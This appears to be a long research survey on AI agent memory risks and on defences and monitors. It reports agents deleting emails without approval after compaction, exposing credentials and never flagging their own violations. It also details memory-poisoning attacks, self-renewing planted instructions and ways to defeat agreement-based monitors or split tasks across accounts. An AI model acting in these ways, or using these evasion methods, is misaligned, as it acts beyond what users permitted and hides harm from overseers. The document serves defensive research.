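A human annotator checked 855 pairs of answers and found that the judge was too strict. The annotator confirmed only 81 of the 161 cases that the judge marked as memory-induced violations, and found none that the judge had missed. On the registrar stream, the annotator confirmed only 29% of the marked cases. The published rates are therefore upper bounds. If that share held throughout, a published registrar rate of 0.4 would be about 0.12 after correction.

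Some of the measured rise may come from the judge's errors, although Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that these errors raise all the rates equally and cannot create an upward trend. In their audit, the judge wrongly flagged 17% of safe answers written with memory, but only 5% of those written without it. One common error was to treat a student's own record, sent to that same student, as a leak. The agent can send such a record from memory only after it has been saved, so this error could become more common as memory grows.

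### Three ways for harmless notes to cause harm

The first mechanism is leakage between contexts. When an outside committee of creditors asked about the state of a portfolio, the agent gave them a figure from its memory that was meant for internal use, a count of 85,088 active transactions.

Outdated information caused a different failure. An email thread contained a corrected ZIP code and a request to confirm the address, but the agent used the old ZIP code from its memory.

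Summaries can also combine facts into something new. One email set an employee's severance pay at £15,000, and another set a colleague's at £25,000. The agent's memory summarized these as payments of £15,000 to £25,000 for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000.

### Tool-using agents with routine memories

Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested OpenClaw and SecLaw. Both platforms give agents access to a computer's files and command shell, and their agents keep memory in plain text files. In a typical case, a user asks for a script that checks whether a service is running, and the agent saves a note about how to do this. When the user asks for the check in a later session, the agent follows its own note and exposes a password.

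The researchers ran 20 probes of this kind. Before each one, they filled the memory with 0, 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 tokens (word fragments) of routine, unrelated developer conversations. The credentials were unique strings, so a program could search for them in the agent's answer, its files and its tool-call log. Because this test needed no AI judge, it is better evidence that the rise is real.

Violations became more common with more memory in all seven combinations of model and platform. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the steepest increase and Claude Opus 4.6 the smallest. GPT-5.4's violation rate levelled off at 0.10 (two of 20 probes) on OpenClaw but reached 0.30 (six of 20) on SecLaw. With so few probes, the individual rates are rough, and the consistent increase matters more. No agent flagged its own unsafe behaviour, so an operator relying on agents' self-reports would have missed every violation.

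The researchers suggest that a long memory weakens the effect of safety instructions, and that frequent talk of configuration files makes handling credentials seem normal. The experiment varied only the amount of developer conversation, so it cannot separate these two explanations. One way to separate them would be to fill the memory with cooking recipes instead.

### A monitor that predicts violations at retrieval

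A memory can cause this kind of violation only if the agent retrieves it, so a monitor can check the retrieved memories before the model writes anything. Al-Tawaha and colleagues' monitor extracts the people, organizations and attributes mentioned in the request and in each retrieved memory. It then checks where the request and the memory match and where their contexts differ, for example when a request about one patient retrieves a memory of another patient's treatment. It also uses each memory's age and similarity to the request.

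The monitor's recall was 0.970 on the medical stream and 0.984 on the registrar stream. Its F1 scores were weaker, at 0.692 and 0.573, though still better than those of six alternatives, including monitors based on US medical and student privacy rules. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of alerts that are real:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Working backwards gives a precision of about 54% on the medical stream and 40% on the registrar stream, so roughly half of the alerts were false. The share of false alerts would be much higher in ordinary work. If 30% of the medical test cases were violations, the monitor's false positive rate would be about 36%. At that rate, if only 10 of every 1,000 real requests led to a violation, the monitor would raise about 10 correct alerts and 350 false ones.

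A third of all requests is too many for people to review, but a harness can automatically remove the flagged memory, answer without any memory, or send the request for verification. Removing a memory does little harm unless the answer needs it, as it might if the memory records a patient's allergy. The experiments measured the monitor's predictions but not the effects of these responses. They also treated the AI judge's verdicts as correct, so the monitor's high recall partly measures its agreement with a judge that flags too much.

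### Restrictions lost in compaction

A monitor that checks retrieved memories cannot detect that a restriction has disappeared. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. In all 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before the conversation reached 100,000 tokens. The harness then compacted the conversation, and a scripted user asked the agent to carry on but did not approve any deletion. The agent went on to delete emails in 30 of the 100 sessions.

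The summary kept the restriction in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in two of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). When the user repeated the restriction right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. Keeping the restriction in the prompt therefore helps, but a harness policy that holds every deletion until the user approves it would be safer.

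To measure the problem more widely, the researchers built ConPACT, a test suite that inserts restrictions and preferences into long chats, tool-using sessions and research sessions. On average, compaction kept only 17% of these restrictions and preferences. Retention varied widely with the method and the type of session, and for GPT-5.4-mini it ranged from 6.7% to 98% across settings. It was much higher in short sessions, reaching about 90% in tool-using sessions of 10,000 tokens. In a separate test on 126 restrictions from real software projects, no method kept more than 28.6%.

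The 17% figure comes mostly from small or open-weight models and from restrictions that the researchers had inserted into unrelated conversations. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested larger models on long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule and the tenth about two. Each summary builds on the one before, so nothing restores a lost rule. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 of the three rules, while those by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51.

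Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which summaries kept 81% of the users' 269 instructions. Summaries dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build. They dropped a larger share of the two kinds that matter most for safety: about 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

An operator who tracks only task success could miss this loss, because Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same on their tasks however early the harness compacted their context. Losing a rule does not always lead to a violation. In Salle and colleagues' runs, cheating began before the first compaction, so lost rules cannot explain why it started. The inbox experiment is better evidence that lost restrictions change behaviour, but it used only one model.

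### Keeping restrictions outside the summary

Shah and Kathrotia suggest that rewriting a conversation causes the loss and that shortening alone does not. They cite a comparison in which replacing old tool results with placeholders solved as many coding tasks as summarizing did. But Salle and colleagues point out that both methods kept the original task prompt, so neither could lose the rules in it. ConPACT also included a method that keeps only the last five turns, without rewriting them, and this method lost almost all of the inserted restrictions. The loss therefore depends on whether the user's own instructions stay in the context.

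In Wang, Zhang and colleagues' repair, a small language model reads each user message and copies any restriction or preference to a separate list, which the harness attaches to every summary. The list captured 90% to 95% of the inserted instructions. Compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%, almost as high as when the researchers attached the correct instruction themselves. They used two-option questions to measure compliance, so the original 54% was close to the 50% expected from guessing.

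Asking the summarizer to take more care was less effective. With a prompt written to preserve such instructions, retention in chats stayed below 40%. Salle and colleagues also used a prompt that asked for constraints that should persist, but the models still dropped them.

The extractor adds instructions to the separate list as it finds them, so a harness would also need a way to remove a restriction that the user has withdrawn.

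### Authority gained in consolidation

Consolidation can keep a claim while losing the limits on how an agent may use it. For example, a third party's report that a user lives in Seattle may become the note "The user lives in Seattle". The agent may then change the user's profile as if the user had asked for it. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) call this authority collapse. The claim may well be true, but its source had no authority to change the profile.

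The researchers built 350 pairs of conversation histories. Both histories in a pair contain the same claim and lead to the same later task, but the user states the claim in only one of them. In the other, the claim comes from a tool, a third party or the assistant itself. They ran the pairs through seven methods of writing memories, most of them based on popular products, and tested each method with seven models.

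At least one claim gained authority in 48 of the 49 combinations. The exception stored none of the 350 unauthorized claims. On average, 17.8% of the unauthorized claims gained authority, 8.2% kept their limits, and the remaining 74% never reached memory. More than two-thirds of the stored claims therefore gained authority. A memory system can look safe mainly because it stores few of the unauthorized claims, even if most of those it stores gain authority.

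When the researchers told models to keep the claim, 55.8% of unauthorized claims gained authority. The share fell to 9.9% when they also told models to preserve who made the claim, how certain it was and whether the user had endorsed it.

The researchers then gave agents the stored claims and a task that depended on them. The agent should act on a claim if the user made it, but not otherwise.

| What the agent receives | Forbidden actions taken | Permitted actions taken |
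|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Claim and a general warning about memory | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| Claim and its source, described in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| Claim and a correct authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| Claim, source and correct label | 2.7% | 53.9% |
| Claim and the lowest authority label in the conversation | 5.1% | 5.1% |

When given only the claim, the agents acted about equally often in both cases, as the theory predicts when the input doesn't distinguish them. The general warning made them act less often in both. Using the lowest label in the conversation blocked almost everything, a problem that information-flow systems also have when labels are too broad. Only a label specific to each claim prevented most forbidden actions without reducing permitted ones.

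An operator would not start with correct labels, so the researchers tested predicted ones. A model identified the message that supported each memory, and ordinary code turned the sender's role into a label. Forbidden actions fell from 59 of 350 cases to none, while agents completed about 40% of permitted tasks either way. That share stayed low partly because consolidation had already dropped many of the user's claims, which labels cannot restore.

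These labels record who made a claim but not which cases it covers. The manager gave the purchasing agent both approvals for express shipping, so the general permission derived from them could carry the highest label. The transfer records described earlier would still link that permission to the two narrower approvals.

A note can also mislead an agent by sounding too certain. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) describes how memory software turned a casual, hedged remark into a firm, dated statement, which an agent then relied on to grant unauthorized access. Lin and colleagues cite a related test in which stored notes sometimes sounded more certain than the user had been, and editing the notes made agents rely on them less. Keeping the original wording does not help if the speaker was confident and wrong. *Manufactured Confidence* therefore recommends that no important decision rest on a single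 memory, which matters even more when memories may have been planted deliberately.

### Memories that go out of date

A note can be accurate when the agent saves it but wrong a month later. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) simulated tasks in which the right answers reversed partway through. After the reversal, a system that kept every memory active succeeded 21.0% of the time, less often than one with no memory, which succeeded 30.9% of the time. The TEPA system, which moves contradicted memories to an archive, succeeded 95.0% of the time.

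These simulations used simple programs instead of language models, so the percentages do not predict how a real agent would handle conflicting notes. The researchers also gave each fact a clear key, such as a particular user preference, which made contradictions easy to find. TEPA retires a memory only after at least three outcomes under the same key. That may be soon enough for a tool that has stopped working, but it is too late for a supplier's bank account, where even one wrong payment is unacceptable.

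Often the new information does not mention the old fact. A user who cycles to work may later say they have broken a leg, and an assistant should then stop suggesting bike routes. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested 400 such situations, and the best model handled only 55.2% of the questions correctly. Systems often found the newer remark but still acted on the older one. A purchasing agent could make the same mistake by continuing to pay a supplier after reading that another supplier had taken it over.

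Letting a model correct its own memory has risks too. In *StaleBench* (2026), a model decided whether to keep, rewrite or delete old entries whenever a new fact arrived. It deleted facts unrelated to the new one, and for 13.3% of the facts tested, a search of the memory afterwards returned no version at all. *PACMI* (2026) found that a system that overwrote old memories answered only 42% of questions about earlier values. The paper's own system, which tracks whether each memory is still valid, made 3 errors on 300 questions of all kinds, while the best alternative made 29. Marking an old entry as inactive is therefore safer than erasing it. An investigator may also need the old entry to explain a payment made while that entry was current.

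### Measuring drift in behaviour

An operator could measure whether the agent's overall behaviour is changing instead of examining individual memories. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes an Agent Stability Index that combines 12 measures, including how similar the agent's answers are over time, which tools it uses, how well several agents coordinate, and how often people have to intervene. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly stable. The index triggers an alarm if it stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions.

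Rath's results come from simulation. The best-known is a 42% fall in task success, from 87.3% to 50.6%, across 847 simulated workflows that Rath designed to imitate systems built on GPT-4 and Claude 3 models. The significance tests show that groups within the simulation differed, but they cannot show that real agents drift. Parts of the paper could easily mislead readers on this point. The limitations section refers to data from financial services and to "observation windows" of up to 18 months, as if Rath had watched real agents.

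The proposed remedies are also simulated. Rath projects that summarizing an agent's history every 50 turns would reduce drift by 51.9%. But in the experiments on real models, summaries dropped restrictions and consolidation gave claims more authority than their sources had. Rath's projection is therefore not enough to justify adopting regular summarizing as a safety measure.

The index could still be calculated from real logs, but it would hide some serious changes. No single measure contributes more than 0.10 to the total, so if an agent starts with a perfect score of 1 and two measures fall to 0, the index is still at least 0.80, which is too high to trigger an alarm. Because the index measures change rather than harm, an agent that improved quickly could also trigger an alarm.

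Al-Tawaha and colleagues' fixed probes give an operator a more direct test. Each week, the purchasing agent's operator could disconnect the payment tool in a test copy of the agent and ask it to order office chairs that nobody needs urgently, once with the agent's memory and once without it. If the copy chooses express shipping only with the memory, the memory is the likely cause. If it has switched to express shipping in both runs, the operator should look for a change in the model, the prompt or the tools. Repeating a few dozen such probes would give a weekly score, and a cumulative sum could detect a slow rise in it.

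## Experiments on planted memories and the detectors meant to find them

An attacker can also plant harmful content in an agent's memory. Planted memories are easier to study than accidental ones, because researchers know which records they planted and can count how many a detector finds. But these counts cover only attacks that somebody has already designed.

A planted memory causes harm only if the agent saves it, retrieves it later and then acts on it. Studies often measure only some of these steps, which makes their success rates hard to compare. Lin and colleagues list one attack that steered the agent in 76.6% of the cases where it retrieved the planted memory, but in only 35.6% of all cases.

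### Why retrieval favours planted records

In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) planted false accounts of past successes in the memory of a data-analysis agent. The agent, which ran on GPT-4o, saves records of completed tasks and uses them as examples for new ones. Its memory held 100 records that described sound ways to clean data or build models, and 10 planted records that recommended unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping a validation step. When the agent searched its memory for help with 12 ordinary requests, it retrieved 48 records. Of these, 23 (47.9%) were planted, although planted records made up only 9% of the memory.

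The search ranked records by how similar they were to the request, without checking whether the advice was sound or who wrote it. The planted records had the wording of common requests and carried labels such as "validated" and "safe". The agent also ran two searches, one matching words and one matching meaning, and combined the top three results of each, so a planted record had to reach the top three in only one of them.

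The experiment measured retrieval and did not count how often the agent followed the bad advice, so 47.9% is not a rate of harm. The setup also favoured the attack, because the agent ran code from a malicious document and that code built the entire memory, including the 100 sound records. An agent with thousands of its own records on the same subjects might retrieve the planted ones less often.

### Why truncation and summaries do not reliably remove them

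*Zombie Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) measured agents' actions as well as retrieval. The agents, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash, first did tasks that led them to a malicious web page. They then did 20 unrelated tasks, and the researchers counted how often the agents carried out the attacker's command.

One kind of memory kept only the most recent text, so ordinary prompt injections disappeared once the memory filled up. The researchers' planted instruction made the agent bring that instruction back into the context at every step, so it was always recent and was still present in every later round. An age limit on memories does not help if the agent keeps renewing them.

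The other kind of memory stored separate notes in a database of 3,000 entries and retrieved those closest to the current task. After 300 rounds of exposure, it contained about 240 planted copies, compared with about 100 for ordinary injections. The researchers had worded the planted text to match many different topics, and when the agent retrieved 50 entries for an unrelated task, about 23 were planted copies. As in *MemoryGraft*, less than a tenth of the memory supplied nearly half of the results. But 300 rounds is a lot of exposure, so this result doesn't show the effect of one bad page.

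Summarizing helped more. The attack succeeded in about 77% of rounds when the agent saved its raw history, about 12% when it saved written reflections, and between 3% and 15% when it saved refined lessons. The summaries left out much of the planted text, just as they leave out users' restrictions. They would probably not protect the purchasing agent, though, because a good summary would keep something as short and useful as a supplier's account number.

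Three defences that changed only the prompt left the attack success rate above 60%. One of them put markers around the current web page and told the model to ignore any instructions between them. Retrieved memories appeared outside the markers, so the model was no longer told to ignore an instruction once the agent had saved it to memory.

### Checking each read and write

The most direct defence is to inspect memories as the agent saves and retrieves them. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* describes an open-source tool from the security organisation OWASP that does this. The tool looks for signs of prompt injection, secrets and personal data, changes to protected entries, and entries of unusual size. It also compares hashes to detect changes to values that should stay fixed. A policy file determines whether the tool allows, redacts, quarantines or blocks the content.

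In a test, the tool caught 37 of 40 attack payloads and raised no false alarms on 15 benign samples. Two of the missed payloads were access tokens slightly longer than the pattern the tool searches for, and the third was a block of data just under the size limit. The median check took 59 microseconds.

With only 15 benign samples, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 18%, by the usual 95% bound. More importantly, each case ran on a fresh copy of the tool with no history. The tool checks for entries that suddenly grow tenfold, which would have caught the third miss in normal use, but here it had no earlier value to compare. The test therefore provides no evidence about whether the tool detects content that builds up gradually.

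The purchasing agent's note would pass most of these checks. An operator could do better by storing suppliers' account numbers as protected entries, so that the tool flags any attempt to change one. The payment tool would also have to take account numbers only from those entries, because otherwise the agent could save the thief's number in an ordinary note and use that.

More advanced content checks have the same difficulty. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites a benchmark in which detectors based on language models missed 66% of poisoned memories. One of its examples is a note to always prioritise urgent-looking emails, which seems reasonable until a phishing email arrives. *MemLineage* (2026) adds that once a model has rewritten planted text as its own summary, only provenance can distinguish it from a legitimate summary.

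Srivastava and He propose that the agent digitally sign each record of a task it has completed and validated, and ignore unsigned records. They did not test this. Signing should stop records that an outsider inserts. But the purchasing agent wrote Monday's note itself, so a signature would show only who saved the account number, not whether the number is right.

### Comparing memories with one another

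Wei, Yang and colleagues built A-MemGuard, which judges each memory by its effect on the current task. It retrieves several related memories and has the model reason from each one separately. If one line of reasoning diverges from the rest, A-MemGuard removes the memory that produced it. It also saves the faulty reasoning as a "lesson" and makes the agent revise later plans that resemble it.

Wei and colleagues report that this defense cut attack success by more than 95% in their main tests, and by more than 60% for attacks in which the agent's own mistakes become new memories. They assume that planted records are a small minority of the memory. However, the defense compares only the memories that the agent retrieves for the task, and *MemoryGraft* shows that planted records can be a small minority of the memory but nearly half of what the agent retrieves. For some requests, they could be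 the majority.

A-MemGuard might also discard a legitimate correction because it disagrees with older notes. If a supplier changes banks, for example, the only note with the correct account number will conflict with many old ones.

### Removing a memory and replaying the failure

After an agent has caused harm, *MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) automatically tests each memory that the agent retrieved in the failed task. It deletes the memory from a copy of the store, replays the task and records whether the harm disappears. It also scores how strongly each memory contradicts similar ones. It then adds the two scores, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and deletes the memories with the highest totals.

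The researchers tested MemAudit on a question-answering agent and a shopping agent, both with planted memories. With GPT-4o, the attack success rate fell from 70% to 0% for the question-answering agent and from 83.3% to 0% for the shopping agent. Deleting the same number of memories at random did not help. Using only one of MemAudit's two scores left the attack success rate between 32% and 48%.

The audit's results depend heavily on how its scores are weighted. On the question-answering task, the attack success rate for GPT-4o after the audit was 34% with a replay-score weight of 0.4, 0% at 0.6, and 29% at 0.8. An operator with a different agent would not know the best weight in advance, so the drop to 0% is probably optimistic.

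MemAudit suits the purchasing agent's case quite well. An investigator could delete Monday's note from a copy of the memory and replay Thursday's request with a dummy payment tool. If the agent then used the supplier's old account, the note probably caused the misdirected payment. But somebody must first notice that the money went to the wrong place. The investigator also needs either the harness's log of which memories the agent retrieved or a way to repeat the search.

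### Training a model to predict the replay

Replaying a task for every retrieved memory before each action is too slow. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) runs the replays in advance and uses the results to train a model that predicts what a replay would show.

DriftGuard starts from a saved point where the agent has retrieved four memories but has not yet acted. One run continues normally. In another, GPT-5.6 Sol first rewrites one of the memories to remove any suspected harmful instruction or association while keeping the useful facts. Both runs start with the same tools, data and random seed, so the researchers can attribute differences between them to the rewritten memory. They record four kinds of change.

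| Change | What the pair of runs has to show |
|---|---|
| Action | The agent's next action has a different tool, different arguments or different steps |
| Attack | The attack succeeds with the original memory and fails with the rewritten one |
| Violation | The agent breaks a policy with the original memory and not with the rewritten one |
| Task | The agent fails the user's task with the original memory and completes it with the rewritten one |

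Suppose the rewrite removed the thief's account number from the purchasing agent's note, and the agent then paid the supplier's old account. Comparing the two runs would show that the rewrite changed the agent's action, stopped the attack and let the agent complete its task correctly, but not that it prevented a violation, because the company's rules had permitted the payment to the thief.

The researchers repeat each comparison three times and take a majority vote on each kind of change, so an action with four memories requires 12 altered runs. They use the results to train a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to estimate the probability of each kind of change. Its input is the user's request, the task history so far, the memory in question and the other retrieved memories. It does not receive the planned action or anything that happens afterwards, because a live monitor would not have that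 information.

The trained model scores every retrieved memory before each agent action. DriftGuard takes the highest of the four probabilities. If it reaches a set threshold, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrites the memory, and the agent continues with the new version.

### How many harmful memories DriftGuard finds

MPBench, which covers six classes of memory attack, was the hardest of the three detection tests. When the agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, only 4.12% of the memories it retrieved were harmful. Each detector ranked the memories from most to least suspicious, and Pan and colleagues scored the rankings by average precision. This is the share of harmful memories among those ranked at or above each harmful one, averaged over all the harmful ones. A random ranking scores about 0.0412, the base rate of harmful memories.

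DriftGuard scored 0.2415 on a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1. The best prompted model, Claude Opus 5 with a few worked examples, scored 0.1297.

At a false positive rate of 10%, DriftGuard's recall was 55%. With this base rate, 412 of 10,000 retrieved memories would be harmful. DriftGuard would flag 227 of them, along with 959 of the 9,588 harmless ones, so about one in five of its flags would be correct. For Claude Opus 5, the share would be about one in seven. If only one memory in 1,000 were harmful, as could easily be true in ordinary work, about one in 180 of DriftGuard's flags would be correct.

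Removing the task history lowered average precision on MPBench from 0.2415 to 0.1423. Shuffling the history lowered it to 0.0948, so a shuffled history was worse than none. This is good evidence that a monitor judges a memory better when it also has the events that led up to the memory's use. The exact scores are less certain, since another comparison in the paper gives 0.2212 for the complete detector on the same benchmark.

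### How well the agents worked with DriftGuard

Pan and colleagues also compared DriftGuard with other defences by running agents with planted memories. The table shows their results for MemoryGraft's attack on Mem2ActBench, a set of tasks in which agents need their memories to use tools correctly. They measured the added time separately, on 100 tasks.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed | Time added per task |
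|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 38.3% | |
| SMSR | 37.0% | 45.7% | 17.2 seconds |
| GPT-5.6 Sol inspects each memory | 20.2% | 52.0% | 8.5 seconds |
| A-MemGuard | 13.7% | 60.4% | 6.2 seconds |
| DriftGuard | 4.2% | 75.1% | 1.5 seconds |

SMSR changes the set of retrieved memories, runs the agent several times and takes a vote on the action, which is why it is slow. DriftGuard needs no extra runs of the agent. It spends about 80% of its added time rewriting memories and the rest scoring them.

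DriftGuard also had the lowest attack success rate against two other attacks and on two other sets of tasks, but its advantage in tasks completed was sometimes small. On STATE-Bench, a set of longer workflows, agents under MemoryGraft's attack completed 53.1% of tasks with DriftGuard and 53.0% with A-MemGuard. Pan and colleagues adapted the competing defences to these tests themselves, and A-MemGuard reduced attack success on Mem2ActBench by about 72%, well below the reduction its own developers reported.

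Agents completed more tasks with DriftGuard even though its flags could be mostly wrong, because it rewrites a flagged memory instead of deleting it. A false alarm therefore often leaves the useful content in place. But task success collapsed when the researchers lowered the threshold until DriftGuard rewrote nearly every memory. They chose the threshold separately for each set of tasks, using examples with known answers, which an operator would first have to collect. They reported task success only under attack, where part of the gain comes from recovering tasks that the attacker had hijacked.

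### Harm spread over several memories

MemAudit and DriftGuard change one memory at a time. Suppose the purchasing agent has saved the thief's account number in two notes. If an investigator removes one note, the agent finds the number in the other and still pays the thief. Each note then seems to have no effect, although together they cause the theft.

This is a likely reason MemAudit stopped working when planted memories became common. On the question-answering task with GPT-4o, the audit stopped the attack completely when 20% of the memory was planted, but left attack success at 60% when 25% was. In the shop, attack success after the audit rose from 0% with 15% planted to 86.7% with 24%. Tan and colleagues explain that planted memories begin to support one another, so they no longer contradict their neighbours either.

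Harm can also depend on several fragments that are harmless on their own. One note might say that a supplier is moving to a new bank, and another might list an account number without naming its owner. If the agent needs both to make the wrong payment, removing either prevents it, so MemAudit should find them through its deletions. DriftGuard's rewriting may miss them because neither note contains an instruction or claim that looks harmful. Its developers also discard training pairs in which the rewrite failed to remove the suspected cause, so the training data would contain few examples of this kind. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not capture interactions between memories.

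Testing combinations of memories would fix this for small sets. Four memories have 15 combinations, so a full test needs 15 altered runs instead of four. Twenty memories have more than a million combinations, so an investigator would have to choose which to try.

Methods that rely on agreement have a related weakness. According to *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), A-MemGuard works against attacks that plant few records, but fails when an attacker plants so many consistent forgeries that they become the majority. *SMSR* (2026) describes votes in which planted answers win even as a minority, because they all have the same wording while the honest answers vary. If four of ten answers are identical and the six honest ones are all worded differently, a program that counts matching text will choose the planted answer. Comparing meanings instead of wording would help, but it would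 add another judgement that could be wrong.

In *MemShield*, Deshmukh and Das check the metadata of a batch of memories for signs of coordinated planting, because the text of each memory may look ordinary. For the purchasing agent, a warning sign might be several notes about the same supplier that all came from one unfamiliar website.

### What it costs to withhold useful memories

Most of an agent's memories are harmless, so a defence also needs testing when nobody is attacking. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four simple defences on ordinary long conversations and asked the agent 255 questions about those conversations in each of three runs.

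A filter for injection phrases never blocked anything. A provenance check could not have blocked anything, because the data had no record of sources and the check treated every message as the user's. A language model that screened each message before the agent saved it blocked 0.4% of them. When the same model instead judged each memory at retrieval, it withheld 2.2% of them.

The agent retrieved ten memories per question, so even at this small rate, the check withheld at least one memory for 14.9% of the questions. An annotator examined 50 of the withheld memories, and the author decided four uncertain cases. They found good reason to withhold only two of the 50. Another 26 were relevant to the question.

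Accuracy still hardly changed. It rose by 0.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval of −2.6 to +3.8. The agent answered correctly without the check and wrongly with it in only three of the 26 relevant cases. The other memories were often enough for a correct answer. An operator who tracked only accuracy would therefore miss most of the wrongly withheld evidence.

The retrieval check judged each memory without the question or the message it came from. It judged the memory again each time the agent retrieved it, and withheld each rejected memory 2.4 times on average. Bhowmik suggests giving the check the question and the original message but did not test this. DriftGuard's better results with the task history make the idea promising. The retrieval check added only 3.0% to token use, and all four defences together added 4.5%.

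Small changes in accuracy are hard to interpret in such tests. The agent's accuracy rose 4.7 points when the other model-based check blocked three messages per run, but blocking a message also changes which memories the agent extracts from later messages. In one conversation, accuracy differed by as much as 9 points between versions of the memory even though no defence had blocked anything.

### Quarantine, deletion and rollback

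A harness can quarantine a suspect memory by keeping it but no longer returning it to the agent. A person can then delete the memory, or release it if the alarm was false. Quarantine is especially useful for memories that mix planted and legitimate content. The recovery tool in *memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for memory operations, deletes planted entries but quarantines mixed ones for human review.

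Deleting the original entry may not remove its effects, because the agent may have already copied the content into a summary or used it to learn a new procedure. Lin and colleagues cite an experiment with agents that learn new skills from earlier ones. Removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance, while removing everything derived from them recovered more, but not all of it.

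Deleting everything derived from a source can destroy a lot of useful memory. Lin and colleagues describe LinEra, a system that treats each memory as depending on all the text the model could read when writing it. When the model summarized whole sessions, deleting 1% of the conversation's messages erased 73.0% of the memories, and the agent's score on questions fell from 27.8 to 13.8. When the model wrote memories from four messages at a time, the same deletion erased only 3.8% of them, and the score fell from 31.8 to 30.7. Operators who expect to delete memories can limit this loss by having their agents write memories from short passages.

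When planted memories are too numerous to remove one by one, Tan and colleagues suggest rolling back the memory to an earlier state. OWASP's tool saves snapshots for this purpose. A rollback does not require anyone to identify each planted record, but it loses every legitimate note saved since the snapshot. It can also restore information that somebody has since deleted, such as a former contact's phone number, unless the harness reapplies later deletions. The operator also has to block the source of the planted content, or the agent may read the same page and save that content again.

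Restoring the memory does not reverse what the agent has already done. After removing the false account number, the purchasing agent's operator would still have to search the trace for every payment that used it and ask the bank to recover the money.

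## Simulated traffic: detecting one harmful task split across accounts

When a harmful task is split across accounts, the agents working on it share no memory, so inspecting an agent's memory does not help. The provider holds every transcript but has to work out which few belong together. Real operations can be large. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three rival AI laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to copy Claude's abilities.

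Live traffic is a poor test for this kind of monitor because nobody knows how many split tasks it contains. Researchers therefore mix known attacks with harmless conversations and count how many of the attacks the monitor finds.

### Joining the sessions of one account

The problem is easier when all the sessions belong to one account. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) describes a monitor that keeps an inventory for each user. Experts first break each kind of harm into the parts it requires. After every session, a language model reads the agent's outputs and identifies which of those parts they contain. The monitor adds these parts to the user's inventory and never removes them, so harmless or repeated sessions do not dilute the evidence. It flags the user when the inventory contains a set share of the parts of any one harm.

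On 336 test scenarios, a monitor that judged each session separately had a recall of 44.6%, and Magnet had 75.0%. Another monitor, which gave a model the 20 most suspicious messages from across all of a user's sessions, had a recall of 72.0%, so most of the improvement came from joining the sessions and only a little from the inventory. Both figures depend on the experts having listed the right parts in advance, and the attacks covered only two kinds of harm. A user who works in computer security could also fill a permanent inventory over several years through legitimate work.

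Magnet joins sessions by user ID. If someone uses five accounts, Magnet keeps five separate inventories, and perhaps none of them will be full enough to trigger a flag.

### Clustering requests as they arrive

In May 2026, Brown and colleagues published a monitor for detecting cyberattacks that someone has divided among many agents. It matches requests by their content, whichever account they come from.

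The monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. It keeps even low scores because several weak signs may add up, whereas a standard monitor would only flag requests that score high enough.

It then converts the request into an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. A request at (0.8, 0.3) is close to one at (0.9, 0.2) and far from one at (0.1, 0.9), so the first two are probably about similar things.

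Next, the monitor compares the embedding with the centres of existing clusters (groups of similar earlier requests) and assigns the request to the nearest one. This is called online clustering because the clusters change as requests arrive, without the monitor having to re-sort the whole history. In an early version, requests from one task sometimes landed in several neighbouring clusters, which delayed detection. The final version therefore gathers evidence from related clusters.

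Each cluster stores only its most suspicious entries, without duplicates. When there is enough evidence against the current request or its cluster, the monitor calls a second language model. This model receives a summary of the cluster and a list of excerpts, each with its score and session identifier, and decides whether to allow or deny the request. It is instructed to give a lot of weight to matching activity in different sessions, and not to deny a request merely because it mentions software vulnerabilities or security exercises.

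### An example with invented scores

Suppose a standard monitor flags any request that scores at least 0.8. The clustering monitor also calls its second model when the three highest scores in a cluster add up to at least 1.2. Brown and colleagues use a more complicated rule. Five accounts send one request each.

| Time | Account | Nearest cluster | Score | Three highest scores in the cluster | Sum | Result |
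|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | A | One company's server | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Allowed |
| 9:10 | B | Cooking | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | Allowed |
| 9:20 | C | One company's server | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.3 | 0.7 | Allowed |
| 9:40 | D | One company's server | 0.1 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.8 | Allowed |
| 10:05 | E | One company's server | 0.6 | 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 | 1.3 | Second model called |

The standard monitor flags nothing. An operator could lower its threshold to 0.3, but then it would also flag every harmless request that scores 0.3 or more. The clustering monitor reacts to the combined evidence, which it adds up over time, as a cumulative sum does, and also across accounts.

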